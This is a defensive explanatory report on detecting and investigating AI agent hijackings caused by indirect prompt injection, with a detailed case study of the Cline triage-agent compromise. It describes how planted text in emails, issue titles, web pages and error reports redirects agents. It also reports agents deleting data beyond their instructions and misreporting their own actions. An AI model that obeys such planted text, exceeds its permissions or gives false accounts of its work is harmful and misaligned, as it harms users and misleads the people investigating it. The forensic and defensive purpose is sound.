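# Reporting and Investigating AI Agent Hijackings Caused by Third-Party Content

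## What agent hijacking is and why it is hard to investigate

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a browser, a shell, an email account or a payment service. Much of what it reads is third-party content, meaning anything that neither its user nor its operator wrote, such as web pages, incoming emails, code repositories and responses from outside services. Anyone who can write such content can put instructions in it to try to make an agent treat them as its own orders, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. An agent is hijacked when the injection succeeds and it acts for the author of the content.

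The weakness behind agent hijacking is older than AI. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes it to systems that lack a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Investigators face a less familiar situation, in which money has been moved or a file is missing, the agent responsible had authorized access, and the records are split among several companies.

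### The agent loop

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to summarise an email from a caterer. The agent framework, which is the software around the model, combines its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request into an input and sends it to the model. The model outputs a tool call to open the email. The framework runs the call, receives the email's text as the tool result, adds it to the input and sends the longer input to the model. The model then writes a summary, and the loop ends.

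Now suppose that the caterer's email contains, below the menu, an instruction for any software reading it to add a tasting session to the recipient's calendar. The model receives this instruction in the same input as the user's request. It may just summarise the instruction, but it may also produce a calendar call. If the agent has a calendar tool and nobody has to approve its use, the framework will run the call, even though the user never asked for an appointment.

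Real products work in much the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex appends each tool result to the previous prompt, so the old prompt stays unchanged at the start of the new one. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, and third-party text that came in with the third call is still in the prompt at the thirtieth. The exception is compaction, in which the framework replaces older messages with a summary to save space. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent toolkit, warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive compaction. This can make an investigation harder, because a planted instruction can remain as a paraphrase in the summary after its original wording has left the model's input.

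The entries in the input carry labels. Codex ranks messages by role, from system through developer and user down to assistant, and marks tool output as tool output. (Anthropic's toolkit reports tool results in the same message type as text that the user adds mid-session.) But labels only influence how a model treats text and don't guarantee it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently, and a properly built query keeps them apart. A language model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, and does not enforce any such separation. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the result as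 a mismatch of authority, because the author of a web page has the right to decide what the page contains but not what the agent does.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Defences lower the odds of a hijacking, but measurements of how well they work become outdated as new attacks are developed. When CAISI tested a Claude model from October 2024, the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time, and attacks that CAISI's testers then developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Although the model is long out of date, the gap is still a good reason to plan for hijackings that defences fail to stop.

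### Attempts, flaws and incidents

An attempt is planted text that somebody has found, such as the caterer's email while it sits unread in an inbox. A flaw is a weakness that somebody has shown to be exploitable. If a researcher shows that an assistant creates appointments based on an incoming email, that is a flaw, even if no attacker has ever used it. An incident is an event in which an attacker's text hijacked an agent and harm followed. The unwanted tasting session is a hijacking but hardly an incident. The OECD's definition of an AI incident also requires harm, so the OECD would at most call it a hazard.

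Even experts mix these up. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines incidents as events that cause harm, but it uses the heading "EchoLeak Incident" for a case study of a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. Under the definitions above, EchoLeak is a flaw. Automatic alerts also cause confusion. Microsoft's products can flag a conversation as a possible attempt to get round the model's safeguards. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* (2026) notes that Microsoft's guidance treats such a flag as a signal, not a confirmed attack. Flag counts therefore measure suspected attempts.

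*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely the numbers can differ. It reports a test campaign with 694 completed runs of agents working in a simulated bank. Planted text reached the agent in 378 of them. A fixed rule about what the user had authorised classed 23 runs as incidents. Five of those came from groups of runs in which no planted text arrived, so the agent had overstepped without any help from an attacker. That leaves 18 that an injection could explain. The rule could not classify 277 runs. Across the 432 runs in the two groups that received attack text, the incident rate is therefore about 4% if none of the unresolved runs were incidents, and about 41% if all of them were.

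All this took place in a laboratory, with complete logs and a written rule. A public count that combines attempts, flaws and incidents from news stories and vendor notices has neither. Its total can rise because attackers or researchers are more active, or because someone has started using a new detector.

### Who holds the evidence

| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the accounts and permissions the agent had, the damage | The full assembled input, the model's reasoning |
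| Deployer (the organisation that runs the agent) | Prompts, tool calls and results, stored documents | The inside of the model |
| Framework maker | Source code, versions, change history | Customers' runs, unless it also hosts them |
| Model provider | Text sent to the model and returned, the customer's account, the model itself | What a tool call did in the outside world |
| Website or platform owner | The page or message, its edit history, the posting account, server logs | Which agent read the text and what it did next |

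One company or person can fill several of these roles. OpenAI makes both Codex and the models behind it, and a programmer who runs Codex on a laptop is both user and deployer. Even so, the available evidence is incomplete. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) examines a single incident at three levels of access and finds that different evidence can be collected at each. The deploying firm can collect the prompts, customer history, tool-call traces and policy-check logs, but it cannot examine the model itself.

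The programmer with the laptop also has an incomplete record. According to Bolin, OpenAI's server writes the system message and decides the order of the first items in the prompt, so the client never holds the exact input. The client receives the model's reasoning as a readable summary plus an encrypted block. If a customer has opted for zero data retention, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data, so the customer cannot read the encrypted block and OpenAI has no stored copy to decrypt.

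Website and platform owners may have hosted the planted text or been affected by what the agent did. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) covers the second case. The affected service can see the harmful actions, source accounts and network traffic, but cannot tell which vendor's model or which customer's session produced them. The vendor has logs that would identify the session, but no efficient way to find it among all the others. The paper's example is the 2026 intrusion into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI separately found odd activity inside one of its own evaluations. Third-party content did not cause that intrusion, but the evidence would have been split between the platform and the vendor in the same way if it had.

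Records can also go missing or conflict. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which someone forwards an agent's email into a ticketing system, which strips out the data about the run that produced it. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) considers a case in which a customer's system attests that it blocked an action, but the service provider's log shows that the action took effect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for shared infrastructure to join such records, because each organisation's logs otherwise stay within that organisation.

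More logging would make hijackings easier to investigate, but the logs contain people's mail, files and private questions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that pseudonyms and aggregation do not fully protect such data, since attackers can sometimes recover the identities. Microsoft, in a post on incident response for AI, acknowledges that minimal logging and short retention leave investigators with less evidence, and advises organisations to settle the trade-off between privacy and evidence before an incident. That seems right, since logs that were never kept cannot be created afterwards.

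### How a hijacking differs from an ordinary intrusion

Agent hijackings are hard to investigate because the malicious input is plain text, the agent acts with valid credentials, and running the model again may not give the same output. In an ordinary break-in, investigators look for things that should not be there, such as a malicious program or a login from an unfamiliar machine, and they can often replay the attack to confirm what happened.

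Malicious instructions in plain text have no reliable signature. David C advises against relying on filters for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction without limit. Even when investigators find the text, they may not be able to show that it caused the agent's action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, describes a simple log in which an agent fetches a web page and later calls an email tool. An investigator can see both events and still not know whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. Tracing the cause is harder when the agent also continues its proper job. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that publishes a software release as its user asked and, between the legitimate steps, registers an attacker's access key and wipes its own working memory.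 An auditor who notices only the wiped memory could miss the key, which still does damage.

A hijacked agent's valid credentials also make the attack harder to spot. A thief with a stolen password often leaves a strange device or address in the access log, but a hijacked agent connects from its usual place, as itself, and uses a permission its user gave it. In a classic "confused deputy" attack, an outsider induces a program to use privileges that the outsider lacks, and David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Whether the user meaningfully authorised the action depends on what they wanted. Microsoft (2026), announcing a playbook for investigating its AI services, tells investigators to check whether agents used their access as expected. Yet it describes the underlying data as metadata first, covering identity, time and resource, none of which shows what the user had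 asked for.

Hijackings are also hard to reproduce because the same attack can succeed on one attempt and fail on another. When CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over repeated ones. A failed replay therefore does not rule out the suspect text as the cause. Yun and colleagues had this problem with the one case that qualified for their removal test, even though they had set the models' randomness to zero and fixed the random seed where the provider allowed it. They ran the case twice unchanged and twice with the suspected source removed. The incident did not recur in any of the four runs, so they could not tell whether the source had mattered. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), concludes that organisations must preserve the model's raw output at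 the time, since they cannot count on producing it again.

### The source and the author

Source tracing means working back from a harmful action to the content that caused it. Yao and colleagues distinguish the injection source, the item that carried the instructions, from the injection point, the tool call that brought that item into the agent's input. In the caterer's case, the source is the email and the point is the call that opened it. An investigator may be able to identify both from the agent's own logs if the logs are good enough. AgentTracer needs the user's requests, the model's reasoning and the tool records, and many investigators will not have all of them. Of the 23 incidents in the simulated bank, only three had a recorded link between the first unauthorised action and an earlier input that could have been its source.

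Author attribution means identifying the person or organisation that planted the content, which the agent's logs can't establish. Tracing the sentence to an email from the caterer's address doesn't prove that the caterer planted it, because somebody else may have been using the account, or the caterer may have pasted in a supplier's menu that already contained the sentence. Settling this takes mail records, account data and server logs from companies that may never have heard of the agent. CoSAI accordingly lists identifying the actor separately from the forensic analysis of the system. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for agent records, sorts evidence into tiers partly to keep the two separate. It expects the tier that is easiest to obtain to predominate in any realistic investigation, and warns that using such evidence against a named party leads forensic systems to confident misattributions.

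The response to a hijacking begins when somebody notices it. Responders then tell the vendor and get a CVE (the public catalogue number of a software flaw), record the case in a public incident database, and meet any legal duty to report the incident and keep logs. Investigators then collect the logs that the product kept, trace the harmful action to its source, and try to find out who planted the content. These tasks overlap in practice. European reporting rules set strict timelines, as CoSAI notes, and a deadline may well pass before anyone knows the cause. How far investigators can trace the action depends largely on what the agent framework was already recording when the hijacking happened.

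## One incident from first report to public record: the Cline package compromise

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with more than five million installations. On 17 February 2026, someone released an unauthorised version of its command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's machine. The compromise probably began about three weeks earlier, when an attacker hijacked an agent that Cline used to sort bug reports. Much of the evidence is public because Cline develops its software on the code-hosting site GitHub.

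### An unanswered report

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an automated GitHub workflow that used Anthropic's model Claude to analyse and answer each new issue in the project's public bug tracker. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands, so an outsider could put instructions in an issue's title and have Claude carry them out. The workflow also shared stored build files with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions, which gave a hijacker a way to reach the publishing credentials.

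The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the flaw in late December. Khan (2026) writes in *Clinejection* that he first reported it on 1 January, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email to Cline's listed security contact. He emailed a Cline developer on 8 January and sent the chief executive a direct message on 18 January. Neither replied. He sent another email on 7 February, received only a ticket number, and published his findings two days later.

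Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms the report of 1 January and acknowledges that Cline did not address it until Khan went public. In a message that Khan reproduces, Cline called its response time unacceptable and promised timely handling of reports that arrive through GitHub or its security inbox. The promise suggests that nobody had been checking those channels reliably. Cline does not say in either statement whether anyone had opened the report or why nobody acted on it.

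### From the planted issue to the incomplete fix

While Khan waited, an account called glthub-actions, with a lowercase L in place of the "i" in "github", copied Cline's repository at 03:39 UTC on 28 January. Twelve minutes later it opened issue 8904 on the real project, with instructions for the triage agent in the title. Five minutes after that, it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". The issue has since disappeared from GitHub, but Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the original title from GH Archive, a public archive of GitHub events. The account kept opening and closing test issues until 31 January.

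Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly publishing jobs failed in an unusual way. Khan, who was still checking the jobs to see whether anyone was exploiting the flaw, recognised a sign of an attack tool he had released as open-source research.

Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of Khan's post on 9 February and began replacing its credentials. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from somebody who claimed to hold working Cline credentials for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, and for OpenVSX, a marketplace for code-editor extensions. He forwarded the claim to Cline. On 11 February Cline told him that it had replaced all its publishing credentials, and that an audit of every release from 21 December to 9 February had found nothing unauthorised.

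Cline's staff had deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked. They had checked npm's page for managing an organisation's tokens, which showed none active, but that page did not list the exposed token. The audit of releases could not reveal the mistake either, because it could detect a stolen token only after someone had misused it.

### The release and how the databases describe it

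At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, somebody used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to the advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces, the only change from the previous release was an added instruction to install OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Cline's extensions for the code editors VS Code and JetBrains were not affected.

Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that the security company StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Earlier releases had come from an automated GitHub job and carried a cryptographic record of their origin, but this one came from a user account and had no such record. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 UTC, marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 19:30 and revoked the right token.

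In those eight hours, users and automated systems downloaded the package about 4,000 times. The security company Socket, in a report listed in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, says the program usually gets around 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours, so the bad version seems to have been downloaded at about the normal rate. Nobody has published a count of the machines that had OpenClaw installed as a result.

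The advisory rates the severity as low. It describes an unauthorised party using a compromised token but does not mention the triage agent, so a reader searching advisories for agent hijackings would have no reason to select this one. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, shows no CVE for the advisory. A separate OSV entry, *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), lists the same release as malicious code.

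Cline calls the payload benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. Likhith disagrees because OpenClaw has broad access to the machine it runs on and can keep running after the user removes Cline. Likhith also cites a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, although the package installed the latest version, which by mid-February should have included the fix. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* describes the overall impact as low. That rating fits the known damage but understates how serious the compromise was, because whoever held the token could have put any code in the package.

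Incident 1680 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, does include the hijacking. According to the entry, an unknown actor "reportedly exploited" prompt injection in the triage workflow, and Cline is listed as both a deployer of the system and a harmed party. The listed incident date is 17 February, the day of the release, although the planted issue dates from 28 January.

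### What the public records establish

| Step | Public record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cline adds the triage agent, 21 December | Repository history, post-mortem | Established |
| Khan reports the flaw, 1 January | Khan's post, post-mortem | Established |
| Khan's follow-ups, 8 January to 7 February | Khan's post only | Reported by one party |
| glthub-actions opens the issue with planted instructions, 28 January | GH Archive | Established |
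| The triage agent follows the instructions | No published log | Inferred |
| An attacker tampers with the nightly publishing job, by 31 January | Job failures shown in Khan's post | Inferred |
| An attacker obtains the npm token | Post-mortem, later use of the token | Established, but the method is inferred |
| Cline removes the workflows, 9 February | Repository history, GH Archive | Established |
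| The exposed token survives the fix | Post-mortem | Established |
| Somebody publishes version 2.3.0, 17 February | npm registry data, advisory | Established |
| glthub-actions is behind the release | No direct record | Inferred |

The hijacking itself is among the inferred steps. No log of the triage agent's run on 28 January appears to be public. Khan's post includes part of an agent log, but it comes from his own copy of the repository, where Claude followed the planted instructions in every test. This shows that the setup was exploitable but doesn't establish that the attack on the real project succeeded. Cline's explanation of the path describes only what an attacker could do with the workflow. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen.

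The inference is still a good one, because the planted issue came three days before the first suspicious failure, the failures occurred in jobs that held the publishing credentials, and somebody later used one of those credentials. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in but says he cannot be sure the attacker used it. If the attacker got in another way, the release would still be a serious compromise but not an agent hijacking.

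Investigators also lack the script that the planted instructions were meant to run. The attacker stored it in a separate file on GitHub and later deleted it. GH Archive does not record that type of file, and the Wayback Machine had no saved copy. Bargury's report states that the deleted files could not be recovered, but its evidence list marks one of them as recovered. The code that would have fetched the script survives, so the public record shows where the script was stored but not what it did.

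### Khan's copy and the other account

Bargury investigated the case with Raptor, a security research tool built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and published the session. mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026) shows that Raptor first misidentified Khan as the publisher of version 2.3.0 and described the release as a controlled demonstration after 47 days of silence from Cline. Bargury's first notice about the investigation, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, said that Raptor had identified the malicious user within five minutes.

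Khan then got in touch and confirmed that two of the accounts in the evidence were his test accounts, but denied that glthub-actions was one. Raptor withdrew its accusation. The mistake is understandable, because the planted title closely matched the text in Khan's own tests, which predated the attack. But the timing and technique could not show whether the attacker was Khan or somebody who had copied him.

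In an update to his post, quoted by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he did no "overt testing" on Cline's repository and confirmed the flaw on a mirror (a separate copy). The public record fits this. GH Archive places his test issues of 2 January in the mirror, and the only issue known to have carried planted text into the real project came from glthub-actions. However, the mirror was public, as Khan acknowledged, so anyone who found it could read his tests weeks before he published his post. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the technique there. The transcript lists that explanation as medium confidence, which seems right because no record shows the attacker visiting the mirror.

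Little is known about the account glthub-actions, which first appears in the evidence on 26 January and no longer exists. Before targeting Cline, its owner tried a different kind of attack on a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic, which according to Bargury had invited security researchers to look for flaws there. Bargury infers that the owner was hunting for bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, and that the Cline release was probably a demonstration. The harmless payload is consistent with that motive but also with others, and bounty hunters do not normally publish unauthorised software to thousands of machines.

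The evidence that Khan was not behind the glthub-actions account is also weaker than Raptor's confidence ratings suggest. Raptor rated this conclusion as highly certain, citing his denial. It also found that a test comment in a repository owned by glthub-actions used a different callback address from the one in Khan's tests. (A callback address is a web address that shows a tester when planted code has run.) This supports Khan, though the stored record of the comment lists its author as unknown. Nothing published contradicts his version of events.

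It is also unclear who published version 2.3.0. In the transcript, mbgsec has low confidence that glthub-actions published it, because there was no direct evidence. The published report, dated the next day, attributes both the theft and the release to the account with high confidence, but its evidence about the account dates from January. Whoever stole the token could have passed it to someone else before 17 February, or a second attacker could have stolen it separately. The anonymous email of 10 February doesn't settle the question, because nobody has publicly identified its sender.

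### Where the outcome could have changed

Cline's best chance to prevent the release came in January. Khan reported the flaw 27 days before glthub-actions opened issue 8904, and once the flaw was public, Cline took only half an hour to remove the workflows. If somebody had read the report and removed them at any point in those 27 days, the planted issue would have had no agent to hijack. Cline already had a private reporting channel and a security address, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to report flaws through a disclosure programme, but all of these depend on somebody reading the reports.

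Khan could have kept his mirror private, which might have denied the attacker a working example. This would not necessarily have prevented the attack because, as Khan points out, the security company Aikido had already publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration.

After the anonymous email, Cline had another chance to discover that the old npm token still worked. Trying the token would have shown this, whatever the management page displayed. Cline later told Khan that it should have investigated his warning more carefully instead of assuming it had finished replacing the credentials. A record of which token each publishing job used would also have helped, since staff could have checked it before deleting anything.

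npm could also have rejected the release if Cline had turned off publishing by token. Likhith found that earlier releases had used a more secure automated route, and Endor Labs concludes that the attacker got round it with a long-lived token. It seems that Cline had adopted the safer method without closing the old one. An alert to the maintainers might at least have shortened the exposure, because StepSecurity's system flagged the release almost eight hours before Cline deprecated it. The release went out at 3:26 in the morning in California, so such an alert would have had to wake somebody up.

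A preserved log of the triage agent's run on 28 January could have shown whether the agent followed the planted title and what it did next. If Cline had examined such a log at the time, it might have learned of the theft before Khan's post appeared. Cline told Khan on 10 February that it was reviewing past workflow activity, so it may have had the log by then.

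## Noticing that an agent has been hijacked

The public evidence in the Cline case covers what happened before and after the suspected hijacking, but not the hijacking itself. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes agent incidents as multi-step events involving several components. Most ways of discovering a hijacking reveal only some of the steps. A web scan can find planted text and a bank statement can show a loss, but usually only the agent's own records show it following the planted instructions.

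### Demonstrations by researchers

Most public knowledge of agent hijacking comes from researchers who hijack agents themselves. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 199 cases of agents causing harm or being open to attack, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Researchers had demonstrated 89 of them on shipped products, and 76 of those 89 were prompt injections. Another 72 cases caused harm in the wild. Of these 72, 62 involved no attack on the agent and only two were prompt injections.

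Attackers may rarely succeed, or their victims may rarely notice, and a catalogue of public reports cannot show which is true. The count of two is also approximate, because AI models assigned the causes, and when another model relabelled the 72 cases, it agreed on the cause in 55.

A demonstration is still the best evidence that an agent is vulnerable, because someone has seen it follow planted instructions. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that the security company Tenet planted instructions in error reports that coding agents read through the monitoring service Sentry. Tenet confirmed the weakness against more than 100 real targets, with a success rate of 85%. It also found 2,388 organisations whose Sentry projects would accept reports from a stranger. That number measures exposure, since some of those organisations may not let an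 agent read the reports. It doesn't show that any criminal has used the method.

Laboratory tests are better controlled but less realistic. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (August 2026), Gibney set the criteria for success in advance, then sent both harmless and injected emails through a summariser. The hidden text hijacked the summariser every time, but the summariser had no safeguards, so the result may not apply to products that have them.

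Demonstrations also go out of date. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported cases as offline simulations and ran five current models on them. Of the 12 rebuilt prompt injection attacks, 11 caused no harm at first, but several injection attacks worked once the team restored a product detail that the original report had left out. Investigators therefore can't conclude from an old demonstration that today's version has the flaw, or from a failed repeat that the flaw is gone.

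News coverage can add to the confusion by grouping different flaws together. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents four findings from July as sharing a single flaw. In one of them, a rogue browser extension forges a user's click to start tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. This attack needs no planted text, so searching for planted text would not uncover it.

### Scans and security telemetry

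Researchers can also search for the planted text itself. In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software first selected pages that contained well-known injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified the text by its purpose and by whether it seemed out of place, and people checked the results. The later stages were needed because most of the initial matches came from articles and research about prompt injection.

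Most of the genuine cases were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete files, but Google judged them crude and attributed most to individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google did not publish the number of pages behind that percentage, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also did not say whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot, which matters because a snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one of 2 billion. Interest in these attacks may well be growing, but the report includes no examples of an agent obeying the text.

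*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to giving an absolute rate. The researchers searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, covering 1.2 billion web addresses, and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. This is a lower bound, because they searched for known phrases and would have missed unfamiliar or non-English wording. The count also includes harmless and defensive text, so it isn't the baseline for Google's 32%. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions, of which only 13 were meant to extract data.

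Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models would follow the instructions. They asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained 100 of them, with each page in four formats, and the models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received plain text had the highest rate, at 8%. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't show how often a full agent would take a harmful action.

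About two-thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already had planted text then, so a large count in a scan doesn't necessarily mean a wave of new attacks. By January 2026, about a third of the instructions that the team had found in ordinary page elements were gone, so an investigator who visits a page months after a hijacking may not find the text that caused it.

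Security companies also find planted instructions through telemetry, the data their products and monitoring systems collect. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published 12 cases in March 2026 and identified 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing the instructions. The most common aim was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by destroying data, at 14.2%. Attempts to get past AI content moderation made up 9.5% according to the report's text but 5.5% in its chart. Khodayari and colleagues point out that neither Unit 42 nor Google estimates how common planted instructions are across the web.

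Unit 42's most striking case is a scam advertisement with 24 attempts on one page to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad checker. Because it has little information about which attacks succeed, it rates severity by what the text is meant to make an agent do, so text that no agent has ever obeyed can be rated "critical".

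The security company Forcepoint described ten more live examples in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (April 2026). Sewani found them by searching for four common trigger phrases, and warns that the same phrases appear in security articles. The examples include a request for a $5,000 payment, a command to delete files and an attempt to make an assistant write a poem instead of answering. Sewani concludes that every case ends with an action in the real world, but gives no example of an agent taking one. The payment example is on a site that Unit 42 had already listed, so adding the two sets would count it twice.

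It is also unclear how organised the people behind these pages are. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thinks the similar wording on several sites suggests organised tooling. Copying could explain the similarity too. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions in their collection, many of which were pranks or attempts to protect content.

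### Criminal use in the second half of 2026

Criminals are now selling tools for indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes tools sold on closed forums that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, at prices from about $150 a month. Proofpoint examined sample output, so its evidence goes beyond the sellers' advertising. However, it doubts that agents would process the text in one of the PDFs as the seller intended, and it had not seen attackers use hidden instructions in emails regularly or on a large scale. It adds that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation. Cybersecurity Dive repeated the price and the list of formats in August, but it cited Proofpoint, so its article is not independent evidence.

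The evidence that criminals have tried the technique is stronger. In July the security company Zscaler described two sets of malicious websites, one running a payment scam and the other impersonating the cryptocurrency service DeBank. SC Media reported that Zscaler had linked the payment scam to a GitHub account with ten related repositories, and described the DeBank impersonation as unsuccessful. Zscaler also tested the sites on its own agent with several models, which can show whether an agent would obey but not whether anyone lost money.

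The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, says that the campaigns caused unauthorised payments and financial losses, but Zscaler's own summary of the findings describes what the sites were attempting. Without an identified payment or victim, both campaigns are better classed as attempts.

### Signs closer to the agent

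Monitoring packages and build systems can reveal what an attacker did after a hijacking. StepSecurity, for example, noticed that the unauthorised Cline release had not come from the usual automated job. This kind of alert can show that a release is abnormal, but not how the attacker got in. It may also miss a hijacked build agent that publishes through the normal route, since the release would have the expected record of origin. Nor can it detect the many hijackings that don't involve a package, such as one that makes an agent forward an email.

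Alerts inside a product can come from the model or from software that monitors its behaviour. In the summarising tests by Khodayari and colleagues, commercial models pointed out the planted text in 25% of runs and small models in 5%. Nobody had asked the models to look for it, so a dedicated detector might do better. In six runs, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway. An alert from the model therefore shows at most that suspicious text reached it, and the lack of an alert is very weak evidence that the agent wasn't hijacked.

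Behavioural alerts can flag a hijacking without recognising the text that caused it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends watching for changes in the mix of tools an agent uses, sudden increases in calls to outside services, and loops. These signs can also come from a software bug or an unusual task, and a hijacked agent that makes one ordinary-looking payment may show none of them. General security products may also miss a hijacking. Tenet says its attack got past the software that monitors computers and web traffic because nothing about it was recognisably malicious.

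Users sometimes notice a strange message or a missing file before any alert appears. They know what they asked for, so they can usually tell whether an action was authorised, but they usually can't see why the agent took it. Khodayari and colleagues found that 87% of planted instructions were invisible to a person viewing the page. Odd behaviour can also look like an attack but have an innocent cause. In one case described by Wang and colleagues, an assistant built with the OpenClaw agent shortened its conversation history, lost the user's instruction to suggest deletions without making them, and deleted more than 200 emails.

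People discover some losses only later, when they check an account or need a missing record. By then the harm is certain, but its cause may be harder to establish because logs have expired or the page has changed. People may also blame the wrong thing. According to a news headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 reports they collected, mostly for details such as a date, number or model name.

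### The first hour

Suppose the caterer's customer discovers that the agent has paid a deposit to an unknown account. The customer's company must first stop further payments without destroying the evidence. *SoK* recommends revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its queued tasks and taking a snapshot of the environment it runs in. Responders should also save the logs, the conversation, the documents the agent retrieved and its stored memory. Where possible, they should do this before ending the session, because ending it may delete some of the material.

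Responders should not rely on the agent's explanation. Wang and colleagues note that agents misreported their own actions in several incidents, including one in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Responders should also be careful about giving suspect text to another AI agent, since it could hijack that one too. Unit 42 begins its report by warning AI agents not to follow the examples in it.

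Judging by the numbers from Wang and colleagues, ordinary error is the most likely explanation when an agent causes harm. But unnoticed hijackings would be missing from their data or counted as errors, so the numbers can't rule out an attack. The type of harm is another clue. Data loss was the most common harm in real incidents, few of which involved attackers, while most of the demonstrated injections disclosed data. A file sent to a stranger is therefore more suspicious than a deleted one, although the difference may only reflect researchers' preference for demonstrating leaks.

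The quickest check is to compare the payment service's log with the agent's tool calls. If the agent made no matching call, somebody may have used its credentials from elsewhere. If it did make the call, responders can look for the account number in the user's request, in saved instructions and in everything the agent read beforehand. Finding it only in the caterer's email would make a hijacking the leading explanation but wouldn't prove it, because the email might contain an ordinary invoice that the agent paid by mistake. Responders can also check whether the text around the number gives the agent instructions, which would suggest an injection, or only requests payment from the customer, as an invoice would.

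| Explanation | Early signs | How a wrong diagnosis shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | Third-party content tells the agent to take the action, and the user never asked for it | The same harm recurs in sessions that contain no such text |
| Model error | The action is a plausible mistake in the user's task, such as running tests on a live database | Other users' agents do the same thing after reading the same page or message |
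| Stolen credential | The service recorded an action that matches none of the agent's tool calls | Staff replace the credential, and the agent repeats the action with the new one |
| User's own instruction | A request, saved preference or scheduled task covers the action | The supposed instruction turns out to come from a web page, or from a summary of one |

A wrong diagnosis also leads to the wrong repair. A company that mistakes an error for a hijacking may install a filter for planted instructions, which won't stop a test from deleting live data. If it mistakes a hijacking for an error, it may correct the payment but leave the email containing the planted instructions in the inbox, where the agent can read it again.

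More than one explanation can be true in the same incident. An attacker may hijack an agent to steal a credential and then use that credential from another machine, as probably happened to Cline. Responders who find a login from an unknown device should replace the credential immediately, but also check what the agent was reading before the theft.

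## Telling the vendor and getting a CVE

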